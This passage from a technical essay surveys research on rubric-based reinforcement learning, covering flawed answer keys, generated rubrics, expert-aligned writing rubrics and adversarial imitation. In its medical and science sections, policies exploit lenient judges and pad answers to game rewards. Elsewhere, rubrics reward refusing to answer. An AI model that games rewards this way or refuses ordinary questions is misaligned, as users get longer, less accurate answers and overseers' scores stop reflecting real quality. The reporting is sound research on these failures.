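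These counts don't show how common flawed keys are overall, because for four of the benchmarks Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Still, they excluded 86 of 202 questions as flawed on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from experts.

Errors in a key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $a$, the key is wrong with probability $k$, and the two are independent. If a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key, the share of rejected answers that are actually correct is

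$$\frac{ak}{ak+(1-a)}$$

A reference key that is adequate for training a mediocre model can be misleading for training an excellent one, because a larger share of the answers it marks wrong are actually correct. If the key is wrong 5% of the time, that share is about 5% for a model that is right half the time and 71% for a model that is right 98% of the time.

### The reward for being right against a wrong key

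TheoPhysEval is a test, and Chandra and colleagues did not train a model on it, but we can easily calculate what GRPO would do with a wrong key. Suppose the key gives 4.2, the true value is 5.1, and the policy writes 16 answers. Twelve give 5.1, one gives 4.2 because it contains the same mistake as the expert's solution, and three give other wrong values.

Only the answer of 4.2 earns a reward of 1, and the other 15 earn 0. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the advantages are

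$$\frac{1-0.0625}{0.242}\approx 3.87 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.0625}{0.242}\approx -0.26$$

Training strongly reinforces the one answer that repeats the expert's mistake. The 12 correct answers get the same negative advantage as the three that were wrong in other ways, so training makes all 15 less probable.

If none of the 16 answers gives 4.2, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem, which wastes computation but does no other harm. A wrong key is therefore most dangerous when the policy sometimes makes the same mistake, as may well happen with a subtle slip in a long calculation.

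Other criteria can reduce the effect of the expert's mistake. Suppose the expert makes an error in the final step and gets 4.2, and the rubric gives 5 points for that value, 3 for setting up the right equations and 2 for checking the result in a simple limiting case. A correct and complete answer scores 0.5, while an equally complete answer that repeats the expert's error scores 1.0. An answer with the right equations, no check and a different wrong value scores 0.3.

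In a group with two correct answers, one answer with the expert's mistake and one that scores 0.3, the average score is 0.575. Both correct answers score below the average, so training still discourages them. But if a third correct answer replaces the one with the expert's mistake, the average is 0.45 and training reinforces all three correct answers. The property criteria then still move the policy toward correct answers, even though the criterion about the final value is wrong.

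A judge with enough physics knowledge might detect the error, but developers often don't want it to overrule the rubric. The evaluation prompt in *PhysMaster* (2025), a paper about an AI system for physics research, makes the rubric the "sole gold standard". The judge may accept equivalent derivations but must not give partial credit on a criterion. Such rules make grading more consistent and limit the judge's mistakes, but they also enforce any mistakes in the rubric.

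A few wrong answer keys don't necessarily ruin training on a large set of problems. If the errors are isolated, the policy can't predict which new problems have a wrong key. Solving every problem correctly is then the best general strategy, although its average reward is 0.95 if 5% of the keys are wrong. The policy can therefore end up more reliable than the people who wrote the keys, much as the chess models benefited when players' errors differed.

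If errors are systematic, however, with many keys following the same outdated guideline or mistaken convention, the policy can learn the pattern and get more reward by repeating it. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimizing for flawed benchmarks can reinforce incorrect behavior and penalize correct reasoning, and they recommend training methods that tolerate some errors in the feedback.

### Expected values in finance

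A correct figure in a finance rubric can also become outdated when a company publishes new accounts. The system in *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) researches such figures anew for each question and cutoff date. GPT-5.6 Sol finds sources, calculates the expected values and writes the rubric. Claude Opus 5, from a different developer, reopens the sources and repeats the calculations. Human experts write the general guidance but not the individual rubrics.

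Lee and colleagues compared the generated rubrics with expert rubrics from three finance benchmarks. They measured how many of the experts' criteria a generated rubric covered. They first counted a criterion as covered if the generated rubric required the same thing, and then only if it also gave the same expected value.

These two measures give a rough minimum for the share of expert criteria that contain an expected value. On Finance Agent Benchmark, a competing method called Qworld covered at least 81% of the expert criteria when the values didn't have to match, but only 17% when they did. The difference must come from criteria with an expected value that Qworld did not supply, so at least 64% of the criteria contained one. The same calculation gives at least 37% for BigFinanceBench and 24% for FrontierFinance. These figures are averages per question, and they depend on language models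 having matched the criteria correctly.

In a blind test, three analysts each compared a generated rubric with an expert one for 45 questions and chose the one they would rather grade with. They chose the generated rubric 107 times and the expert one 21 times, with 7 ties. The analysts worked for the company that developed the system, and their preference doesn't confirm that a rubric's values are right. But Lee and colleagues found confirmed errors in some expert rubrics, and some in FrontierFinance gave credit for many facts that the question did not ask for.

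An expert-written criterion can still have the wrong expected value, and other experts may not find the rubric more useful than a carefully researched one from a model. But whoever wrote the criterion, its expected value limits the reward the policy can get.

FinAutoRubric loosens this limit in two ways. When the sources support several accounting conventions, the rubric contains an expected value for each, and an answer passes if it follows one of them consistently. When several conclusions are defensible, an answer earns credit for a well-supported conclusion and for the evidence and reasoning behind it. GPT-6 Astra earned 86.5% of the points on these judgment criteria, compared with 70.3% on numerical values and 68.6% on other facts. The three figures cover different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

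Across the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra earned 77.3% of the points on rubrics written by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that a weaker model can evaluate a stronger one if it follows expert guidance and checks its sources. They may be right, but some of the missing 22.7% could come from errors in the rubrics rather than in the answers, as in the physics problems. Lee and colleagues did not use the rubrics for training, and they note that experts have not verified these scores.

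### Criteria that no answer meets

A criterion can also fail because it depends on something that doesn't exist. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Amazon in *QUBRIC*. Broad questions tend to produce vague rubrics, so a developer may have a language model narrow the question first. Without further guidance, the model often makes the question look specific by citing an invented guideline, glossary or other document. The model that writes the rubric then has no facts to put into the criteria, so it tends to write criteria that reward refusing to answer and fail every attempt to help.

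At best, such a rubric teaches the policy nothing. If one answer happens to refuse, training makes refusals more probable.

A similar failure can happen with a real source. In one example, a question about safe testosterone levels in men was narrowed to ask for the upper limit in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. The rubric required answers to give the figure 916 ng/dL and explicitly attribute it to the guideline. The society did publish a testosterone guideline that year, but none of the policy's four sampled answers met any of the six criteria.

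Zhang and colleagues avoid this by taking key points from the answers of four strong models and building a realistic case around them. The new testosterone question describes a powerlifter with a level of 1,450 ng/dL and asks for a medical assessment. Its rubric includes ruling out natural causes and looking for outside sources of the hormone. On ten of its 13 criteria, some of the four sampled answers passed and others failed. Across the training set, the method cut the share of criteria that check a specific fact from 66.6% to 37.7% and raised the share that check a chain of reasoning from 5.9% to 24.6%.

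It also produced a better policy. On the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares models' answers in pairs, the score rose from 71.0 before reinforcement learning to 76.5 after it. Realistic cases without the key points raised the score to only 73.6, and rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The criteria alone don't explain the improvement, because Zhang and colleagues also kept only questions of suitable difficulty. Without that filter, the score was 69.7.

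The key points still come from reference answers, but here they help the author design a question that has a good answer and a rubric that separates better attempts from worse ones.

### What a single criterion can reward

Judges can apply criteria more consistently when the criteria state the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading, such as "Explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding", from those that rely on the judge to supply it, such as "gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands".

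They measured four judges' agreement with a fifth using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.72 for criteria that contained the knowledge and 0.61 for those that didn't, although there were only 59 without it. But agreement about whether an answer contains a claim isn't evidence that the claim is true. Judges could all agree that an answer gives the value 4.2 when the correct value is 5.1.

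A criterion that states the answer gives credit for only one conclusion, so the policy can't score higher by reaching a better conclusion than the rubric's author did. This limit does no harm if the stated conclusion is true and the only acceptable one, as in a correct mathematical answer key. Otherwise, the criterion limits the policy to the author's knowledge on that point, though the policy may still surpass the author elsewhere in the same answer.

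A property criterion doesn't have this built-in limit. In the bicarbonate example, the criterion "recommends about 150 mEq" could become "recommends a safe initial dose and justifies it from the patient's condition". A well-justified dose of 100 mEq would then earn the points, as would a better dose that the rubric's author didn't know about.

However, the judge now has to assess whether the dose is safe and the reasons are good. If it can't, a dangerous dose with a persuasive explanation may pass. A criterion that states the conclusion protects against such errors, so it suits cases where the author is confident and a mistake would be serious, as with a drug that the patient must not receive. Where experts disagree, or where the policy already matches the author's knowledge, a property criterion leaves more room to improve, provided that the judge can recognize the improvement.

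## Paper writing: rubrics learned from expert text

In the cases so far, a person or a model wrote criteria from what they knew or from a reference answer. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, instead use published writing to teach a language model what its rubrics should reward. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, they call this method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It is about as close as rubric training comes to imitation, because the experts supply only text, as they would for behavior cloning, and never write or approve a criterion.

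### Judges that preferred the machine's version

Li and colleagues take a published computer science paper, remove its abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and have a model write the missing section from the rest of the paper. They tell the model to stay within about 15% of the original's length, because without that instruction models wrote two or three times as much and scored higher for it.

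Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges compared the original and the machine's version side by side, in both orders, and preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each paper. The machine's version scored higher every time under those rubrics.

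The rubrics failed because their criteria were largely answer-stating. They named the claims, methods and results that a section of this particular paper should convey. A model that summarizes the whole paper in the introduction therefore meets more criteria than an author who deliberately leaves the details for later. Training against such a rubric would encourage models to write these overloaded introductions.

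That argument assumes the originals are better, but Li and colleagues did not have people compare them with the machine-written versions. To choose papers for learning rubrics, they had a language model, Muse Spark 1.1, rate the writing in 400 papers and kept the top 13. Well-written published papers are a reasonable standard, but some of the machine-written sections may have been better than the originals, and the method can't account for that.

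### Learning from the gap

The method adjusts a meta-prompt, a set of instructions from which a language model writes a rubric for each paper. The rubric's author sees the rest of the paper but usually not the missing section. Each rubric has four to six weighted criteria, and the judge rates a section from 0 to 10 on each one instead of passing or failing it. The score $s_m(x,y)$ is the weighted average, with a penalty for missing the target length. A good meta-prompt $m$ is one with a large gap

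$$G(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[s_m(x,y^E) - s_m(x,y)\right]$$

where $y^E$ is the expert's section and $y$ the model's.

Another language model, Kimi K2.6, rewrites the current instructions to widen this gap, using the scores on the training papers and the judge's short reasons. The researchers keep the best of several attempts. They then train the policy with GRPO on the resulting rubrics, learn new rubrics against the improved policy, and repeat until rubric learning can no longer find a gap.

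In a first experiment, Li and colleagues used 52 sections from the 13 papers, with eight papers for training and five for validation. On the validation papers, the gap rose from −4.2 to +2.76 in five rounds of rewriting. Over the run, the originals' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the machine-written sections' average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so most of the change came from lower scores for the machine's text.

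In the learned instructions, criteria about general properties replace most of the criteria that state the answer. The heaviest criterion, with 35% to 40% of the weight, rewards staying within the section's purpose. A single detail that belongs elsewhere limits the score on that criterion to 5. Under the instructions, omission is "a virtue", and the rubric should not penalize an abstract for leaving out methods or datasets.

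### Results on papers, stories and Wikipedia

The policy was Qwen3.5-27B, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. It practiced on 2,244 missing sections from 561 papers. Li and colleagues trained it for two rounds and kept a third round of rubrics for testing only. GPT-5.6 judged the final scores, which the researchers rescaled so that the experts' originals get 10:

| Writer | First-round rubrics | Second-round rubrics | Third-round rubrics |
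|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' originals | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The trained policy scored above the experts on both sets of rubrics it had trained on and slightly below them on the new, third-round set. Li and colleagues rank writers by their worst score across the three sets, which puts the trained policy first with 9.6. On the third-round rubrics alone, it ties with Claude 5.5 Opus. That is still clearly better than the untrained model's 8.4, and the third-round rubrics presumably targeted the trained policy's remaining weaknesses.

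In the second column, eight of the ten models in the full comparison outscored the experts, including the untrained Qwen model, which is odd for a measure of expert quality. The researchers had learned these second-round rubrics against the policy after one round of training, and only that policy did very badly on them. The rubrics seem to have captured that policy's faults at that stage of training rather than what makes expert writing good.

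Li and colleagues ran a single round on other kinds of writing. On the task of continuing stories by Nobel and Pulitzer prize winners, the policy's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model scored 6.8. On sections of high-quality Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. They suspect the judge used in training was too weak for the Wikipedia task.

These scores come from the same kind of rubrics that the policy trained on, so human judgments matter. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) counts 38 such judgments. Li and colleagues compared versions of sections from their own papers without knowing which model had written each one, and they preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 16 times to 2. For stories, they preferred it 19 times to 1.

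Chance would produce a result as lopsided as 16 to 2 less than once in a thousand tries, so the training clearly changed the writing in a way these readers liked. But the readers had designed the method, and they disliked the untrained model's sections for covering too much and giving unneeded details, which the rubrics also penalize. The judgments support the claim that training improved a mid-sized model. They can't show whether it writes as well as the experts, because neither comparison included the experts' originals. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, made a much broader claim when he announced that "we've solved the AI slop problem".

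The main results also don't include a baseline model fine-tuned directly on the 2,244 original sections, so it is unclear how much the rubrics added beyond what training the model to imitate the same text would have achieved.

### Why the target is the expert

Li and colleagues compare their loop to generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network, the generator, produces samples such as images. Another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data instead of the generator. The generator trains to fool the discriminator, much as counterfeiters try to fool the police. In the terms used here, the policy is the generator and the experts' texts are the data. The best possible discriminator is

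$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y)+\pi(y)}$$

where $p_E(y)$ is the probability that an expert writes $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the policy does. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator does best exactly when the two distributions are equal. The discriminator then outputs one half for everything. Training reaches this point if both networks are flexible enough and the discriminator stays at its optimum while the generator improves in small steps.

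Quality does not appear in this formula. Suppose experts include a table comparing earlier methods in 10% of their related-work sections, and the policy does so in 60%. The best discriminator that considers only this feature scores a section with a table at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14, and one without a table at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69. Training against it discourages tables until the policy uses them 10% of the time, whether or not they help readers.

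The search for rubrics has the same weakness. Suppose the tables make the policy's sections better than the experts'. On a criterion such as "makes the differences between earlier methods clear", the originals might score 6 and the policy's sections 9, a gap of −3. On "keeps to continuous prose", the originals might score 9 and the policy's sections 4, a gap of +5. The search keeps the second criterion because its gap is larger, and the next round of training removes the tables.

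As a safeguard, the instructions require the optimizing model to widen the gap based on genuine quality rather than superficial signs of who wrote the text. A sensible optimizer might therefore refuse to penalize the tables. However, it receives only scores and brief reasons, not the sections themselves, so it would have trouble noticing that the policy's version was better. If it did refuse, it would find no gap and the loop would stop. No step in the procedure would reward the improvement.

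The rubrics seem to measure more than whether an expert or a model wrote the text. Experts outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on papers rated as well written, 0.95 on average ones and 0.37 on poor ones. If the rubrics detected only authorship, the lead would be about the same in each group. But even the poorly written papers outscored GPT-5.6, so part of the lead may be a reward for not sounding like a language model.

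### When playing against demonstrations equals copying them

Swamy and colleagues prove that a simpler relative of this procedure is exactly equivalent to supervised fine-tuning. The original method, SPIN, comes from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). For each prompt, the current model writes an answer $y'$ and is then trained as in DPO, with the human answer $y^*$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser.

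In the variant that Swamy and colleagues analyze, the loss is linear in the difference between the two log-probabilities. The direction of each update, up to a constant factor, is then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) \;-\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$$

The first term is the update of supervised fine-tuning. The second pushes down the policy's own answer, and it averages out to nothing:

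$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\right] = \sum_{y'} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y'\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step holds because the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, which cancels the weight $\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$ in the average. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. So on average, generating answers and marking them as losers adds nothing to what the demonstrations provide.

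The theorem requires the linear loss and answers freshly sampled from the policy being updated. The two updates are equal only in expectation, so they will differ on any one batch. Unlike the equivalence for preference data described earlier, the theorem makes no assumption about which policies or reward models are available.

SPIN as published does not meet these conditions. It samples from the previous round's model and uses a logistic loss, because a linear loss can push the score of the model's own answers toward minus infinity. But at the start of each round, the model being trained is identical to the previous round's model, so every pair gets the same weight and the expected update is again proportional to the fine-tuning update. The SPIN paper also proves that, under its own conditions, training settles only when the model's distribution matches the human data's. Until then, each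 round tends to lower the probability of any answer that the model gives more often than people do.

Meta's method is further from the theorem's setting, because its scorer is a short text that a judge applies, and the policy trains on it for many steps before anyone revises it. The theorem still shows that comparing a policy's text with experts' text isn't enough by itself to get beyond demonstrations, but it doesn't prove that expert-aligned rubrics amount to copying. Any further gain has to come from another source, such as the judge's prior knowledge or the restriction to a few simple criteria. The restriction fits the argument by Swamy and colleagues that simple scorers narrow the search.

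### What adversarial imitation achieves in practice

Training a model to match experts can still work much better than ordinary fine-tuning, which often falls far short of that target. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one language model as both policy and critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's and earns a reward for picking the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer instead, and both get partial credit for a tie. Cai and colleagues start from the goal of fine-tuning, which is to make the experts' answers as probable as possible, and derive their method by applying it to models that reason before they answer.

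| Test | Fine-tuning on answers | Adversarial imitation | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Adversarial imitation beat fine-tuning on all three tests, but did worse than training with a verifier on the two tests that had one. The policy won 25% of the poetry comparisons, while a perfect imitator would win about half, so it had not yet reached the imitation ceiling.

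In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of rewarding resemblance to experts from the effect of rewarding quality. They train a discriminator to recognize human work and a policy to fool it. One version uses only the discriminator's output as the reward, while another multiplies that output by the result of a correctness check, so an answer has to be correct before its style counts. On fixing faulty programs, the discriminator alone taught the policy to make small edits, as human programmers do, but did not make the fixes more accurate. With unit tests in the reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small.

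For stories, the check was whether a language model preferred the policy's story to a human one. Combining this check with the discriminator raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, while the discriminator alone made little difference. A discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on their length, which made training unstable. Damani and colleagues got better results by giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

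*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same problem. Labeling all expert text as good and all policy text as bad teaches a critic to recognize style instead of sound reasoning. Its remedy is to count the policy's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and to add expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. Something similar might help rubrics for writing if readers first picked out machine-written sections that were better than the originals.

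### How a frozen rubric could pass its source

Between rounds of rubric learning, the policy trains on fixed criteria. The search infers these general criteria from many experts' texts, and no expert meets them all. In the first experiment, the originals averaged 5.0 out of 10 on the learned rubrics, which leaves plenty of room for a policy to score higher. If one author is concise and another chooses details well, a policy can learn to do both in every section.

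The scores of 11.0 and 11.3 on the first-round rubrics show that a policy can outscore the experts. After the first round, though, the policy scored 7.0 on the second-round rubrics, below the untrained model's 10.4. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization of the first rubrics, which is probably right. But the score would also fall if the policy had become better than the experts in some respect and the new rubrics penalized it for that. Only independent readers comparing the policy's text with the originals could distinguish the two explanations.

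The criteria also limit how a policy can improve. A quality enters the rubric only if the experts show more of it than the current model, since otherwise it doesn't widen the gap between them. A frozen rubric therefore rewards the qualities that set the experts apart from that model, and a policy that surpasses the experts will usually do so by taking those qualities further, perhaps too far. For example, the learned instructions forbid exact results in an abstract, but the abstract of *Escaping the Verifier* gives three, and many readers would want them.

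The stories are an example of overshooting. The model's sentences averaged 13.4 words before training on the rubrics and 27.1 after, compared with 17.1 for the experts. Its semicolon use rose from 0.15 to 1.44 per hundred words, compared with 0.91 for the experts. The trained model was clearly not copying the experts' style, although nobody has shown that its longer sentences are better.

Li and colleagues corrected the drift by multiplying the rubric score by a second reward, which a program calculates from twelve features such as sentence length and punctuation. This second reward directly rewards imitation, since a story gets full credit for a feature only if its value is close enough to that of the author's own continuation, and loses credit if it is too far above or below. Average sentence length fell to 19.7 words and semicolons to 0.93, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

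## Medical and science training where scores rose and quality fell

A simple word count showed that the story model's sentences had grown too long, but its rubric score did not. Faults in medical and scientific answers are harder to find. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for them by having several judges grade the same answers as training went on.

### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in four separate runs, two in medicine and two in science. The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-generated rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same.

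Three frontier models that took no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel. They graded the policy's answers on the same criteria and with the same instructions as the training judge, so any disagreement between the panel and the judge comes from how they apply the rubric, not from what it contains.

On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, mostly erred by passing criteria it should have failed. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

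The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 against about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each field. The strong training judge scored 0.80, while the weak one scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science.

### Credit that the panel would not give

Mahmoud and colleagues measure how much of a policy's apparent progress is false with an exploitation rate. They save the policy at regular checkpoints and look at the criteria that the training judge has newly started to pass. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel members reject:

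$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} \big(1-v_{ik}^{(t-1)}\big)\,v_{ik}^{(t)}\,J_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} \big(1-v_{ik}^{(t-1)}\big)\,v_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

Here $v_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training judge passes the answer to prompt $i$ on criterion $k$ at checkpoint $t$, and $J_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it on that criterion. If the judge newly passes 200 criteria and the panel rejects 80 of them, the rate is 40%.

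| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |
| HealthBench score, best checkpoint | 29.3% | 31.9% |
| HealthBench score, step 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two in three new passes in medicine and three in four in science were for criteria that the whole panel judged unmet. The rate in medicine also rose by about 25 percentage points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

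Some of this rise could occur without any exploitation. A judge that makes random errors will turn some fails into passes even if the policy doesn't change, and once real progress slows, these errors account for a larger share of new passes. But the panel's scores also point to a problem. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by the middle of training and then fell to 36.0%, while the training judge's score peaked much later.

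HealthBench scores showed a similar difference between the two medical runs. The untrained model scored 21.4% on a sample of 1,000 questions. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked after 350 steps and kept nearly all of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain the false passes and sorted the explanations into three groups. In the first, the judge passes an answer that meets only part of a compound criterion, such as one that lists three warning signs when the criterion also asks for an explanation of each. In the second, it credits a point that the answer only implies, such as the need for caution when the answer recommends a small dose. In the third, it accepts a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. In all three, the policy earns full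 credit for something easier than what the criterion asks for.

The policy could have met far more criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the untrained model's instructions, the panel scored its medical answers at 75%, twice the highest score the policy reached when trained with a weak judge. The model evidently had much of the knowledge the rubrics required but, without seeing them, did not select the right points to include.

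This gave Mahmoud and colleagues a way to monitor training without a panel. They have the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measure how much less probable the same answers are when it is given only the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown it. In the weak-judge runs, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, not whether the rubric is any good.

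### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A better judge prevented most of the false credit, but quality still declined. The decline matters more to the question of whether rubrics are verifiers.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. Both judgments produced a winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained policy when using the rubric and the original model when not.

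For the judgments without the rubric, the models rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five general qualities and then overall:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** |

Only completeness improved. Each of the three models, taken separately, also gave the trained policy a lower overall rating than the original.

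Quality fell less with the strong judge. In medicine, the overall rating dropped by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it dropped by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

These results separate two limits of a rubric. Suppose, as a simplification, that an answer's quality is the sum of what it deserves under the rubric and the value $U$ of everything the rubric leaves out. If the training judge's score $\hat S$ exceeds the deserved score by an error $e$, then over a training run

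$$\Delta Q = \Delta \hat S - \Delta e + \Delta U$$

Training raises $\hat S$. A better judge keeps the judging error $e$ from growing, and comparing the judge's verdicts with a panel's shows whether $e$ has grown. The reward doesn't depend on $U$, the qualities that the rubric's author never wrote down, so $U$ could still fall even if the judge applied every criterion perfectly. Stronger models are already reducing judging errors, but preventing a fall in $U$ requires a different remedy.

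### What the rubrics left out

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric criteria by what the judge must check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that, 49.4% of the total, belonged to criteria that require a specific statement, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on what an answer should contain and 22.5% on errors or unwanted content. Some lopsidedness is understandable, because the earlier study of experts' criteria suggested that faults are harder to foresee than good content.

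During training, the policy's weighted score rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria that require content and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria about faults. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the policy met more of the content criteria on a prompt, its answer also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones.

However, the share of claims that were false was not related to how many content criteria the answer met. This suggests that the policy made more claims, with each no more likely to be false. "Factual correctness fell" may therefore sound worse than what happened, although a patient who acts on one false claim out of thirty is still worse off than one who reads ten correct ones. Mahmoud and colleagues also stress that these are correlations and that they did not test the cause by changing the rubrics.

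### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the medical experiment with other models and disputes the explanation. Qwen3-4B was trained on RubricHub's medical prompts, with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each question, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on general criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

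The answers had become about four times as long. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' general criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not get lost in a long text.

The paper attributes the damage to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming one more item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore raise its reward by dropping the key advice and adding a medical term.

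To test this explanation, the researchers changed how the reward combines the criteria:

| Training reward | General criteria | Question-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating with the checklist in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |
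| Weighted sum plus one criterion on focus | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups plus the criterion on focus | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so summing the criteria is part of the problem. Adding a single criterion for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person asking helped almost as much, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the list was missing something. The overall rating is ambiguous evidence because a judge's single rating may also reflect qualities that are not on the list. Even with both remedies combined, as in the last row, the score remains 11 points below the untrained model's. The two explanations seem complementary, but together they leave part of the decline unexplained.

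The same paper also tested training on demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six candidates under its rubric. This model outperformed the policy trained on rubric scores on both measures. It scored 66.3 on the physicians' general criteria, higher than before training, and 35.1 on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, compared with 31.9 for the rubric-trained policy.

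This fits the opening example, in which copying preserved a quality that the expert had never listed. Here that quality may be focus or a sense of proportion. But the fine-tuned model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 41.1 to 36.0, while the score of a policy trained on science rubrics rose to 44.7.

### Training on part of the rubric at a time

If a policy exploits a rubric because the same criteria earn the same points at every step, a developer could keep changing which criteria count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, do this at random. At each training step, they remove a fraction $f$ of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and compute the reward from the rest:

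$$\tilde R(x,y;m) = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ stays in and 0 if it drops out. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, since GRPO could not meaningfully compare them otherwise. At the next step, the program draws a new selection.

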